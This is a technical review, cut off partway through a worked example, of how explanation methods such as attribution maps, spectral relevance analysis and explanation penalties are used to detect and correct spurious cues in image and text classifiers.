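# Using explanations to correct machine-learning models and their training data

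## What does it mean to improve a model with its explanations?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or an email, to one of several classes, using a rule fitted to labelled examples during training. An explanation of one of its outputs indicates which parts of the input, or which training examples, the output depended on. Researchers first developed such explanations so that people could inspect a model before trusting it. Later work uses them to change the model. When an explanation shows that a classifier relies on the wrong evidence, someone alters the training objective, the training data or the finished model so that the classifier relies on better evidence.

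Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) built a small example of the fault in *Right for the Right Reasons*. They added a 4 × 4 grey square to a randomly chosen corner of each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In the training images, they set the square's shade to 255 − 25*y* for the digit *y*, so every 3 had a square of shade 180 and every 7 had a square of shade 80. In the test images, the shade was random. With the squares added, their neural network's accuracy rose from 98% to 99.6% on the training images and fell from 96% to 55% on the test images. When the network mistook a 7 for a 3, two different explanation methods highlighted the square in the corner.

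The square is a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the task. It is also called a shortcut, artifact, confounder or Clever Hans cue. Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) applied the name to classifiers. In causal inference, "confounder" means a variable that influences both a supposed cause and its supposed effect, but many machine-learning papers use it as a synonym for shortcut, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out.

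Ordinary training does not discourage such a cue. It minimises the average error on the training examples, and *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) notes that a model may exploit any feature that lowers that average. Ordinary testing does not expose the cue either. A conventional test set is a fresh sample from the training distribution, the population of inputs and labels from which the training examples come, so a cue that works in training works there too. Exposing the cue requires a shifted test, like the one the random squares provided, in which the cue no longer goes with the label as it did in training.

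A test on shifted data may not exist outside the laboratory until the model is in use. Ross and colleagues retell a case from Caruana and colleagues (2015), whose model for ranking pneumonia patients by risk of readmission learned that asthma lowers the risk, when it actually raises it. The asthmatic patients in the records had better outcomes because they had received better care from the start. More records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the rule, which becomes dangerous only once doctors use the model to decide who gets that care. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* cites earlier work on a similar problem in dermatology, where markings on the skin beside benign moles led a classifier to rate several of them as more suspicious. This significantly reduced its specificity, the share of benign cases that it correctly clears.

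### Attributions and other explanations

The most common kind of explanation in this literature is an attribution, which scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the model's output, or how much changing it would affect that output. An explainer is the procedure that computes an explanation.

Suppose a model must tell 3s from 7s using $x_1$, a measure of how closely the strokes resemble a 3, and $x_2$, the brightness of the corner square on a scale from 0 to 1. It computes the score

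$$s = x_1 + 3x_2 - 2$$

and answers 3 if $s$ is positive and 7 if it is negative. A typical 7 from the training set has $x_1 = 0.2$ and, since its square is dark, $x_2 = 0.3$. Its score is −0.9, and the answer is right. Give the same 7 a bright square, $x_2 = 0.9$, and the score becomes +0.9: the model now answers 3.

The input gradient is the list of slopes of the output with respect to each input. Here it is (1, 3), so a small change in the square moves the score three times as far as an equal change in the strokes. For a linear model, these slopes are the weights and are the same for every input. In a neural network, they differ from one input to the next, and training software can compute them in a single backward pass. If the output is a probability, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, each slope shrinks by the factor $p(1-p)$. At $s = -0.9$ the gradient is about (0.21, 0.62), and at $s = 5$ only about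 (0.007, 0.02). Ross and colleagues acknowledge that input gradients can be too small to be informative far from the boundary between two classes.

The gradient measures sensitivity, which is different from contribution. In the 7 with the bright square, the strokes contribute 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 to the score and the square contributes 3 × 0.9 = 2.7. If the square were completely black, its contribution would be zero, but the slope would still be 3. Binder (2022) argues more generally in *XAI beyond looking at heatmaps* that there are as many definitions of explanation as there are questions about a model.

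Layer-wise relevance propagation measures how much each pixel contributes to a deep network's output score. It divides the score among the neurons in the layer below the output, then repeats the division layer by layer down to the pixels, keeping the total roughly constant.

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) applies to convolutional networks, whose layers produce maps of where a given pattern occurs in an image. It weights each map in a late layer by the average gradient of the class score over that map, then adds the weighted maps to produce a coarse heat map over the image.

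LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs no access to the model's internals. It switches words or image patches on and off, records how the output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more importance to variants close to the original input. Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, limit this linear model to a few non-zero weights so that a person has few components to look at.

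Some explanations use concepts instead of pixels. A concept direction is a direction in a model's internal representation along which activations vary with the presence of one concept, such as a ruler. Researchers find it by collecting the network's activations for images with and without a ruler and fitting a linear classifier that separates the two groups.

A counterfactual is an input changed as little as possible so that the model's output, or one chosen property, changes. In the two-feature model, brightening the square of the typical 7 from 0.3 to just over 0.6 changes the answer to 3, while the strokes would have to go from 0.2 to above 1.1 to have the same effect. Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given prediction or error. For the misread 7, it should identify 3s with squares of a similar shade.

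*Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) sorts the explanations used for correction into input attributions, example attributions, concept attributions and rules. Rules are global explanations, which summarise the logic of the whole model, while the other three are local and explain one decision at a time. A person therefore has to look at many local explanations to find out whether a fault is widespread.

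All of these explanations can be judged by their plausibility and their faithfulness. Plausibility is how well an explanation agrees with what people consider the right evidence. Faithfulness, which some sources call fidelity, is how well it reflects what the model's output depends on. A faithful explanation of the digit classifier is implausible, which is useful because it shows that the classifier relies on the wrong evidence.

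### Explaining, judging, correcting and checking again

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure as an algorithm with four modules: select, explain, obtain and revise. It begins with a model fitted to a set of annotated examples. The select step takes examples from an unannotated pool, either at random or because the model is uncertain about them. In the explain step, the model predicts a label for each example, and an explainer generates an explanation of the prediction. In the obtain step, a person looks at the input, prediction and explanation, then provides the correct label and a correction to the explanation. This correction is usually a feedback mask, which marks the parts of the input that the model should or should not use. The revise step adds the examples, with their labels and corrections,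 to the annotated set and refits the model. The cycle repeats until the budget for questions runs out or the model is "good enough".

Teso and Kersting distinguish three cases that determine what feedback the person gives. If the prediction and its explanation are both right, no feedback is needed. If the prediction is wrong, the person supplies the correct label, and the method assumes that the explanation was wrong as well. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the person names the components that the model should not have used. A loop based on labels alone misses this third case because the predicted label is already correct.

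The algorithm has no separate step for checking, and its stopping rule doesn't define "good enough". Checking matters because removing one cue can leave others in place. In the lecture slides *From Feature Attributions to Next-Generation Explainable AI*, Samek (2024) condenses the loop to "reveal" and "revise" and applies it three times to a collection of skin-lesion photographs, dealing first with skin markers, then with band-aids and finally with rulers. All of this depends on the explanation revealing the cue, which *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* still counts as a significant challenge.

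### Where a correction can enter

*Beyond Explaining* (Weber, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2022) groups the methods by what they modify. Samek, one of the survey's authors, presents data, intermediate features, loss and gradients as separate places where an explanation can be used, and treats pruning, which removes parts of a trained network, as surgery on the model. The table applies each option to the two-feature model, where $w_2$ is the weight of the corner square.

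| Point of entry | What changes | In the two-feature model |
|---|---|---|
| Data | New or altered examples break the link between cue and label | Add copies of each image with the same label and a different square |
| Intermediate features | A mask, rescaling or projection weakens the cue inside the network | Replace $x_2$ by its average before computing the score |
| Loss | The training objective grows when attributions fall on the cue | Add a multiple of $w_2^2$ |
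| Gradients | Relevance scores rescale the parameter updates during training | Start $w_2$ at zero and cancel every update to it |
| Model | Someone removes or edits parameters after training | Set $w_2$ to zero |

A training example like those in the first row is called a counterexample, and it is added to break the link between a spurious cue and the label. The term added in the third row is called an explanation penalty, and it grows when the model's attributions conflict with the feedback mask.

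In a model this small, the five options have almost the same effect, because a single weight carries the whole influence of the square. After any of them, with the constant refitted, the model might compute $s = x_1 - 0.6$, which does not depend on the square. A deep network spreads the influence of a cue over many weights that also serve legitimate purposes, so the options differ in what they require and in their side effects. An explanation penalty requires training and an explainer with differentiable output. A projection can work on a finished network but may remove useful signal along with the cue. Weber and colleagues report significant benefits but warn that success varies with the model, the dataset and the explainer.

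*Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) argues that when people already know the cue, removing it and training on clean data is simpler and more effective than penalising the model for using it. This is hard to dispute for grey squares in the corners of digits. Ross and colleagues, however, prefer to keep the marked features and discourage their use, because human markings may be imprecise. The pneumonia case suggests another reason not to remove a cue, because asthma is a real risk factor and deleting it from the records would discard evidence that a doctor needs. The argument for removal is therefore strongest when the cue is separate from the real evidence. Friedrich and colleagues deliberately chose test data of this kind to allow a controlled comparison, so success on it is weak evidence that a method can handle cues that are hard to separate from the object itself.

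### From annotator rationales to interactive learning

The idea of teaching a classifier with reasons as well as labels predates current explainers. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) applied it to film reviews. One of them went through 1,800 reviews and highlighted the phrases, called rationales, that justified a positive or negative verdict. They made contrast examples from each review by deleting one highlighted phrase at a time. They then trained a linear classifier that was required to be more confident about the original review than about the copy with the evidence missing. For a positive review with features $x$ and a contrast example $v$, the weights $w$ must satisfy $w \cdot x - w \cdot v \ge \mu$, where $\mu$ is the required gap. Highlighting roughly doubled the annotation time for most annotators.

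In that scheme the annotator gave reasons to the model but never saw what the classifier relied on, and so could not respond to it. Teso, Stammer and colleagues name explanatory debugging, by Kulesza and colleagues, as the first framework to make explicit use of explanations in interactive machine learning. Its prototype, EluciDebug, sorted email with a simple probabilistic classifier, showed the words behind each decision and let the user raise or lower their importance. A user could tell it which words to disregard, whereas with ordinary labels they could only mark a colleague's message about baseball as "personal". This direct control required a model whose weights a person could read.

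Ross and colleagues brought the idea to neural networks by penalising input gradients wherever a mask marks the input as irrelevant. Two years later Teso and Kersting put a person back in the loop and named the approach "explanatory interactive learning" (XIL). Their method, CAIPI, turns each correction into counterexamples, which are copies of the input with the irrelevant component altered and the label unchanged. It therefore works with any classifier and any local explainer.

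"Explanation-guided learning" is the broader of the two current names. Gao, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Going Beyond XAI*, use it for techniques that steer a neural network's reasoning through regularisation, supervision or intervention on its explanations, and list "explanation supervision", "attention supervision", "explanation alignment" and "learning from explanation" as related terms. They express the common objective as a sum of three terms:

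$$\min \; L_{\text{pred}} + \alpha L_{\text{exp}} + \beta\,\Omega$$

$L_{\text{pred}}$ is the usual prediction error, and $L_{\text{exp}}$ measures how far the model's explanations depart from ones that people have marked as right. $\Omega$ rewards general properties of a good explanation, such as concentrating on few features, and needs no human marking. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance the three terms. Training with this loss doesn't require a dialogue between person and model, since annotators can finish every mask before training starts. XIL does involve such a dialogue, but some XIL methods, such as CAIPI, leave the loss unchanged.

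Gao and colleagues' survey classifies methods by level of guidance and by technique. The survey by Teso, Stammer and colleagues classifies them by the purpose of the explanations (learning a model from scratch, debugging a faulty one or letting an expert edit it), the kind of explanation the machine gives, the feedback the person returns and how the model uses that feedback.

### Correcting reliance and raising accuracy

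"Improvement" has several meanings in this literature. Samek's list of aims includes better test performance, faster learning, robustness, efficiency, fairer treatment of rare classes and better reasoning. Zaidan and colleagues used rationales to raise accuracy on held-out reviews from 88.5% to 92.2%. The held-out reviews came from the same collection as the training reviews, so the result shows that rationales help a classifier learn more from the same documents. The experiment did not test whether the classifier stopped relying on any particular spurious cue.

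Correcting a model can also lower its measured performance. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues applied XIL to research on plant traits in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*. According to analytica-world's *Trust in AI but not blindly*, a highly accurate network for detecting a plant pathogen had focused on areas of the images that plant experts considered irrelevant, and its detection rate fell slightly after correction. A small loss would be expected if those areas contained a cue that also appeared in the test images and had been helping the network there.

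Friedrich and colleagues measured both accuracy and apparent reliance on misleading cues. On their version of the digits with decoy squares, an uncorrected network reached 78.9% on the shifted test. All six correction methods raised this above 96%, close to the 98.8% of a network trained without squares. On ISIC19, a set of skin-lesion images, the uncorrected network scored 88.4% and no method did better. The paper has no cue-free version of ISIC19 for comparison, so the lack of improvement doesn't show whether the corrections worked. Friedrich and colleagues therefore also computed a wrong-reason score, which measures how much an explanation concentrates on the cue. Six methods and three explainers gave 18 such scores for ISIC19. After correction, 16 of them fell, although the paper describes the reduction as universal. These scores are evidence about the network's reliance on the cue only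 to the extent that the explainers are faithful.

Researchers can also deliberately train a model to rely on the right features or the wrong ones. *GridVQA-X* (2026), a framework for testing explainers on questions about images, uses the same kind of guided training to produce two models for comparison. One follows the spatial relations in the picture, while the other ignores them and exploits misleading statistical patterns planted in the data.

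## Can explanations reveal a spurious cue that nobody was looking for?

Ross and colleagues already knew about the grey square that their explanations highlighted, because they had put it there. Someone auditing a model trained on a million photographs doesn't know which cues to suspect. The auditor may never open an image that contains the spurious cue, or may open one and get a heat map that doesn't clearly show that the model relies on it.

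### Sorting heat maps into groups

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced, deals with the sheer number of images. It sorts the heat maps for one class into groups, so that a person can look at a few examples from each group instead of thousands of separate maps. The original version still required a lot of manual work for every class. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, automated more of it and applied it to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For a class such as "garbage truck", the procedure runs as follows:

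1. Compute an attribution map for every image of the class, for instance with layer-wise relevance propagation.
2. Measure how similar the maps are to one another and link each map to its nearest neighbours. In the resulting graph, maps that highlight similar things in similar places sit close together.
3. Turn the graph into coordinates. If $A$ holds the strengths of the links and the diagonal matrix $D$ holds each map's total, compute the eigenvectors of $I - D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$ that have the smallest eigenvalues. Roughly speaking, these vectors vary little within a tightly linked group and jump between groups, so maps from one group receive similar coordinates.
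4. Run ordinary clustering algorithms on the coordinates, which gives a set $\mathbb{K}$ of alternative groupings.
5. Score the class by how cleanly its groups separate.

The score is

$$\tau = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{K}|}\sum_{C \in \mathbb{K}} R(C),$$

where $R(C)$ is large if the clusters in grouping $C$ lie far apart compared with the spread inside them. A person then starts with the classes that have the highest $\tau$, opens the clusters that lie far from the rest, and decides whether the evidence their images share belongs to the task. The algorithm can't make that last decision.

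Anders and colleagues applied this method to VGG16, a standard image classifier. The class "laptop" stood out because it had a large cluster of near-copies of one computer-rendered laptop on a white background, with different patterns on its lid. The images in one cluster of garbage trucks shared a watermark, and the heat maps were bright on it. One cluster of stoles, a kind of shawl, showed mannequins, with high relevance on the mannequin's head. "Carton" had two watermarks, and "mountain bike" had a cluster with a grey border and a watermark.

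A distinct cluster may also be harmless. For "swimming trunks", the two clusters that contributed most to the separation contained good pictures of swimming trunks. The third-ranked of the 32 clusters contained men's upper bodies, which often appear with swimming trunks but shouldn't be used to identify them. This class separated best when Anders and colleagues clustered attributions for an intermediate layer of the network instead of the pixels.

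To check the score, they judged by eye which classes contained a cue among the 20 with the highest $\tau$, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. Within the top 20, a higher score strongly indicated a cue. Within the other two groups, the ranking was close to chance, and some of the lowest-scoring classes contained cues. A high $\tau$ is therefore a good reason to inspect a class, but a low $\tau$ is only weak evidence that the class is clean.

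A test with planted cues gave similar results. Anders and colleagues made ten versions of the MNIST digits, colouring 20% of the images of one digit in each, and trained a network on each version. They then coloured every validation image to see whether each network misclassified other digits as the one coloured in training. SpRAy's score was high for six of the ten digits. It was low for 2 and 4, where the network had barely learned the cue. It was also close to zero for 8, although that network often classified coloured digits as 8s, so SpRAy missed a cue that the network used.

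Searching a network's internal activations for outliers is an alternative to clustering attributions, but it can miss a spurious cue that appears in correctly labelled images. Anders and colleagues tested this by adding a grey patch of 3 × 3 pixels to small photographs. When they put the patch on images from other classes and relabelled them "airplane", the search found the altered images perfectly. When they put it on a quarter of the real airplanes, the search did no better than guessing. They suggest that the patch is the only evidence for the label in the relabelled images, whereas a real airplane with a patch still looks like an airplane. Most naturally occurring cues are of this second kind.

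### A test with planted cues

SpRAy works only if a heat map shows what the model relies on. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using three tasks: estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays and recognising dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. In the bone-age task, for example, the tag marked the pre-puberty class.

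They then verified that the model had learned the cue. For a cue that goes with class $j$, they took images without the cue that the model did not assign to $j$, added the cue, and measured how often the answer changed to $j$:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x + \text{cue}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big).$$

They called a model spurious if its score was above 0.85, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and every cue. This gave them pairs of models for which they knew what a good explanation should show.

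The three types of explanation were heat maps, concept-based explanations and training-data attribution. The heat maps came from four attribution methods: input gradients and three variants (SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation). The concept-based explanations came from TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which measures how sensitive a class's score is to a chosen concept direction. Training-data attribution used influence functions, which estimate how the error on a test image would change if a particular training image were given more weight.

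Adebayo and colleagues compared heat maps using an image similarity index. They treated scores of 0.2–0.4 as weak, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table shows average results for input gradients and the hospital tag. The "ideal map" highlights only the tag.

| Maps compared | Bone age | Knee | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model and ideal map, tag present | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
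| Normal model and ideal map, tag present | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Spurious model and normal model, tag absent | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

Most demonstrations of explainers report the case in the top row, where the image contains the tag and the auditor suspects it. The heat map then confirms the suspicion reasonably well. The middle row measures false alarms. Models that ignore the tag produce maps that highlight it almost as much as those of models that depend on it, and on the dog breeds their maps match the ideal slightly better. So an auditor who sees the tag highlighted can't tell whether the model depends on it.

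The bottom row simulates an auditor who has only ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heat maps then give no sign of the cue, but the numbers alone don't establish this. High similarity would mean that the spurious model's maps look like a normal model's. Similarity is 0.64 to 0.75 for guided backpropagation, but only 0.32 to 0.42 for the other three methods, which is weak on the paper's own scale. Two normal models trained from different starting points might differ just as much, but the table doesn't include that comparison. An auditor also usually has only one model and nothing to compare it with.

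TCAV did better on false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested those concepts explicitly. But when they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores of the spurious and normal models were statistically indistinguishable. Influence functions returned more tagged training images for a spurious model, but only when the test image itself had a tag, so the auditor had to know which image to pick. The blurred background was the hardest cue to detect. Heat maps did not reliably indicate it, and neither did TCAV, even when the researchers tested for blur explicitly.

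Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely don't deploy) to 5 (definitely deploy). Some participants knew in advance which cues might be present. The others gave a spurious model a median rating of 3 with any of the explanations and 4 without one. The explanations made them a little more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. Those who saw influence functions also gave the normal model a median rating of 3. Among participants who knew the possible cues, only those using TCAV rejected the spurious model, with a median rating of 2.

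### Information that people don't see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) object to how Adebayo and colleagues measured the explanations, because similarity between heat maps has no natural zero and cannot be compared with similarity between lists of training images. To demonstrate the problem, they built an artificial explainer that always highlights exactly the right region and another that outputs pure noise. On the known-cue measure, which corresponds to the top row of the table above, the perfect explainer scored 1.000 and the noise explainer scored 0.965.

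Their alternative replaces the human auditor with a second classifier. They train 100 models that rely on a planted cue and 100 that do not. The second classifier trains on explanations from 70 models of each kind and learns to predict which kind an explanation came from. Its accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 models is the explainer divergence score, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

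The idea comes from information theory. Let $P_1$ be the distribution of explanations from spurious models and $P_0$ that from clean ones, with both kinds equally common. The lowest average loss any classifier can reach, in bits, is

$$1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P_0, P_1),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. A low loss therefore means that explanations carry information about the model's reliance on the cue, whatever form they take. Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy because in practice their classifiers fell short of the ideal and the loss was hard to estimate.

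Every explainer scored above 0.5 on two sets of simple computer-generated shapes, where the cue was a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image. Heat maps from integrated gradients scored between 0.72 and 0.83 on one set and between 0.99 and 1.00 on the other. The most surprising scores came from images that neither contained the cue nor belonged to the class associated with it. On the second set, heat maps of such images still revealed the model's reliance on the cue at least 98% of the time, although a person would see nothing unusual in them.

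This result does not contradict Adebayo and colleagues' finding about human auditors, because the two papers measure different things. Adebayo and colleagues test whether a person, or an image comparison standing in for a person, would notice a problem, while Cardozo and colleagues test whether the explanation contains any usable trace of it. Cardozo and colleagues' classifier was also trained on explanations from 70 models known to rely on the cue in question, an advantage no auditor has. The classifier isn't given a description of the cue, but its training examples reflect the cue's effects. An auditor with a single suspect model and an unfamiliar cue would have nothing to train such a classifier on. The result is still a reason to hope for better tools.

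### Does a bright region mean that the model uses it?

The false alarms also raise the possibility that heat maps highlight features with sharp edges and high contrast, such as hospital tags, whatever the model has learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Feature salience* with a watermark, the kind of cue that made SpRAy known. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the confounded condition, 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images carried a translucent watermark. In the balanced condition, half of the images of each animal carried one, so the watermark didn't predict the animal. In the third condition, no training images had watermarks.

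The confounded networks used the watermark. Their area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well a classifier separates two classes, fell from 0.92 on confounded test images to 0.79 on balanced ones, while the balanced networks stayed at 0.89. If heat maps show what a network has learned, the watermark should be much brighter in the confounded networks' maps than in the balanced networks' maps.

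The watermarked area was hardly brighter in the attribution maps of networks with confounded training than in those of networks with balanced training. Clark and colleagues divided the average attribution inside the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. For all five attribution methods, this ratio was around 2 when the test image had a watermark and around 1 when it did not, however the network had been trained. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, compared with 2% to 3% for whether training had been confounded or balanced. Attributions placed even more weight on the watermark for networks trained without any watermarks. A simple edge-detection filter, which involves no trained model, produced similar maps.

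Part of the attribution in the balanced condition could be legitimate. Suppose one input is $x_1 = a + m$, where $a$ is the brightness of the animal and $m$ is that of a watermark lying over it, and another input is $x_2 = m$. The best model computes $x_1 - x_2$ to recover $a$, so it gives $x_2$ a weight of −1 even though the watermark is unrelated to whether the animal is a cat or a dog. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor. Suppression can't explain the result for networks trained without watermarks, because they could not have learned the subtraction.

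Two further tests suggest that attribution is affected by salience, meaning how much a feature stands out in the image. Clark and colleagues reversed the colour encoding, so that dark pixels had high values. The images contained the same information, but two of the methods now gave the watermark less attribution than the same area without it, and a third did so in two of the three training conditions. In a separate study with photographs of animals and vehicles, they made overall lightness the cue by darkening half of the animals and brightening half of the vehicles. Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in bright images and less in dark ones, whether or not the network had learned to use it.

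The study covers one type of convolutional network, with the explainers on their default settings. It also discards the sign of each attribution, so it can't distinguish evidence for "dog" from evidence against it. A signed map might separate the conditions better. Within these limits, the result undermines the usual inference that a model depends on watermarks if a watermark is bright in the attribution map.

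SpRAy might therefore group the garbage trucks with a shared watermark because the watermark stands out, whether or not the classifier needs it. The coloured digits are some evidence that visual prominence isn't the whole explanation, since the score stayed low for the two digits whose colour the network had barely learned. Each digit had a different colour, though, so differences in brightness may have contributed. It is safer to treat a cluster as a hypothesis and test it as Adebayo and colleagues tested their models, by adding the suspected cue to clean images and checking whether the classifier's answers change.

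### Several shortcuts in one dataset

Another way to separate reliance from salience is to compare the heat maps of several models on the same image, because an eye-catching object should be bright in all of them. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, August 2026) compares three models. The first is the model under audit. The second, a reference model, learns the same task from data in which a suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex, is balanced across the labels. The third learns to predict the attribute itself.

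For each image, the method divides the three heat maps into a grid and ranks the cells by attribution. It then removes from the audited model's ranking, and from the attribute model's, whatever the reference model's ranking can predict. If the two remainders $r_{\text{audit}}$ and $r_{\text{attr}}$ still agree, the audited model is emphasising regions that indicate the attribute and that the task doesn't require:

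$$\rho_{\text{shortcut}} = \operatorname{corr}(r_{\text{audit}},\, r_{\text{attr}}).$$

The cells' contributions to this correlation form a shortcut map. Swapping the roles of the reference and attribute models gives a task map. The method then breaks the maps of all images down into eight recurring patterns, so that averaging over the whole dataset does not hide a shortcut present in only some images.

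In a model that classified hair colour from photographs of faces, the shortcut maps concentrated on the lower part of the image and the task maps on the hair. Of the ten images most typical of one pattern, nine showed men and eight showed people with blond hair, and the model got nine of the ten wrong. In chest X-rays, where the suspected attribute was sex, the shortcut maps concentrated around the breast shadow or below the lungs.

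Achara and colleagues then tested whether these regions affect the predictions. Covering the shortcut regions in the image had inconsistent effects. Inside the network, they multiplied the features at each location $i$ by

$$\gamma_i = (1 - s_i)(1 + t_i),$$

where $s_i$ and $t_i$ are the strengths of the shortcut and task maps there, each between 0 and 1 and with their overlap removed. This weakens shortcut regions and strengthens task regions without retraining the audited model. They measured the gap in accuracy between the subgroups with the best and worst results. One such step reduced the average gap in all ten combinations of dataset and network, although three of the reductions were smaller than the standard deviation between training runs. Shuffling the locations generally had no effect or did harm.

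The table shows the gap for vision transformers, in percentage points, before the intervention and after five rounds. Achara and colleagues recomputed the maps in each round. The last column shows the gap for the balanced reference model.

| Task and suspected attribute | Before | After five rounds | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour, gender | 24 | 14 | 7 |
| Fluid around the lungs, sex | 37 | 17 | 10 |
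| Bird type, background | 42 | 24 | 6 |
| Tumour tissue, medical centre | 32 | 25 | 11 |
| Melanoma, image source | 38 | 32 | 14 |

The improvement is smallest in the last two rows. Medical centres or image sources can differ in staining, colour calibration or resolution, which affect the whole image, and weakening only the shortcut regions did not reliably help on these datasets. The reference model also has a smaller gap in every row. Anyone who can assemble the balanced data that the method needs could train a model on those data and use that model instead. The intervention is therefore more convincing as evidence that the maps locate real shortcuts than as a way to repair a model.

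The method also depends on someone naming the attribute. It can show where in the image a suspected shortcut lies and which images it affects, but it can't find a shortcut that nobody suspects. Achara and colleagues propose first using other techniques to search for subsets of the data with unusually many errors, then testing, one at a time, the attributes that these subsets suggest.

### Which cues are likely to be found

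The unexpected cues that SpRAy found in ImageNet were mostly visible features with a clear location, such as a watermark, a border, a mannequin or a laptop that appeared repeatedly. A heat map can expose a cue only if the cue occupies a region of its own. Blur, staining and overall lightness do not, and a map that spreads attribution over the whole picture looks much like the map of a model that relies on the object. A cue on the object itself, such as a texture, is presumably just as hard to detect, since the auditor hopes to see a bright region there.

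The chance of finding a cue also depends on how common it is. If a cue occurs in a fraction $p$ of the images, an auditor who opens $n$ heat maps at random sees it at least once with probability $1 - (1-p)^n$. With 20 maps, that is 99% for a cue in one image out of five, and 18% for a cue in one out of a hundred. Clustering improves these odds because it uses every map, but it still needs enough affected images to form a group. It should also have trouble with a cue that occurs in every image of a class, since the cue would not split the class into groups. A person would have to notice it on the ordinary maps.

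Explanations are most likely to miss spurious cues that are diffuse, rare or hard to separate from the object, so clean heat maps are not evidence that such cues are absent. To find them, an auditor has to start from the model's errors or from records of how the images were made, such as which hospital or scanner produced them. The auditor then has to build a test set for each suspected cue in which the cue's relationship to the label differs from that in the training data.

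## How does penalising a wrong explanation change what a model learns?

Once an auditor has confirmed that a classifier relies on a spurious cue, developers can retrain it with an explanation penalty, which increases the training loss when the classifier uses that cue. The feedback mask marks the cue but not the right evidence. Training therefore moves towards whichever other way of fitting the labels gives the lowest loss, which may not be the one people want.

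### The loss, term by term

Ross and colleagues train a network with parameters $\theta$ to give each example $n$ a probability $\hat{y}_{nk}$ of belonging to class $k$. Their loss is

$$L = \sum_{n}\sum_{k} -y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat{y}_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2 .$$

The first term is cross-entropy, the usual measure of prediction error. Since $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, each example contributes the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. This is about 0.1 if the probability is 0.9, and 2.3 if it is 0.1.

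The second term is the explanation penalty. The mask $A_{nd}$ is 1 if feature $d$ should not matter for example $n$, and 0 otherwise. For each marked feature, the term squares the input gradient and adds it to the loss. Unmarked features add nothing to this term, and examples without a mask affect only the other two terms. If the mask covers every feature, the term becomes a general penalty on sensitivity, which Drucker and Le Cun had already used in 1992 to improve generalisation.

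The third term is an ordinary weight penalty (also called weight decay), which discourages large parameters.

Ross and colleagues use slopes of log-probabilities because these worked best in their experiments. One advantage, which a two-class model shows, is that the penalty still acts on examples the model classifies confidently. If $s$ is the score and $p$ the probability of the first class, the slope of $\log p + \log(1-p)$ with respect to $s$ is $1-2p$. In the earlier model of 3s and 7s, where the corner square had a weight of 3, the slope of the probability with respect to the square was only 0.02 at $s = 5$. The slope of the summed log-probabilities there is −2.96, nearly the full weight in size. In this two-class case, the penalty vanishes on the boundary, where $p = 0.5$.

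Ross and colleagues decided against the opposite approach, enlarging the gradients of relevant features, for two reasons. Relevant features should often have small gradients too, because an image of a clear 7, far from the decision boundary, is still a 7 when one pixel changes. Also, nobody knows in advance how large a relevant feature's gradient should be, whereas an irrelevant feature's gradient should be zero.

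Choosing $\lambda_1$ is harder than choosing most training settings. The usual method is to pick the value with the best accuracy on validation data, but those data normally contain the same cue as the training data. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms have about the same magnitude. In their test, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but with a far larger $\lambda_1$ the cross-entropy became negligible and the network did no better than guessing.

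### A two-feature example

A calculation made for this report shows how the penalty redistributes weight in a linear model. Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1. The true feature is $x_1 = y$, and in the training data the cue is $x_2 = 3y$, so both always have the same sign as the label. The model predicts the label from the sign of $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$.

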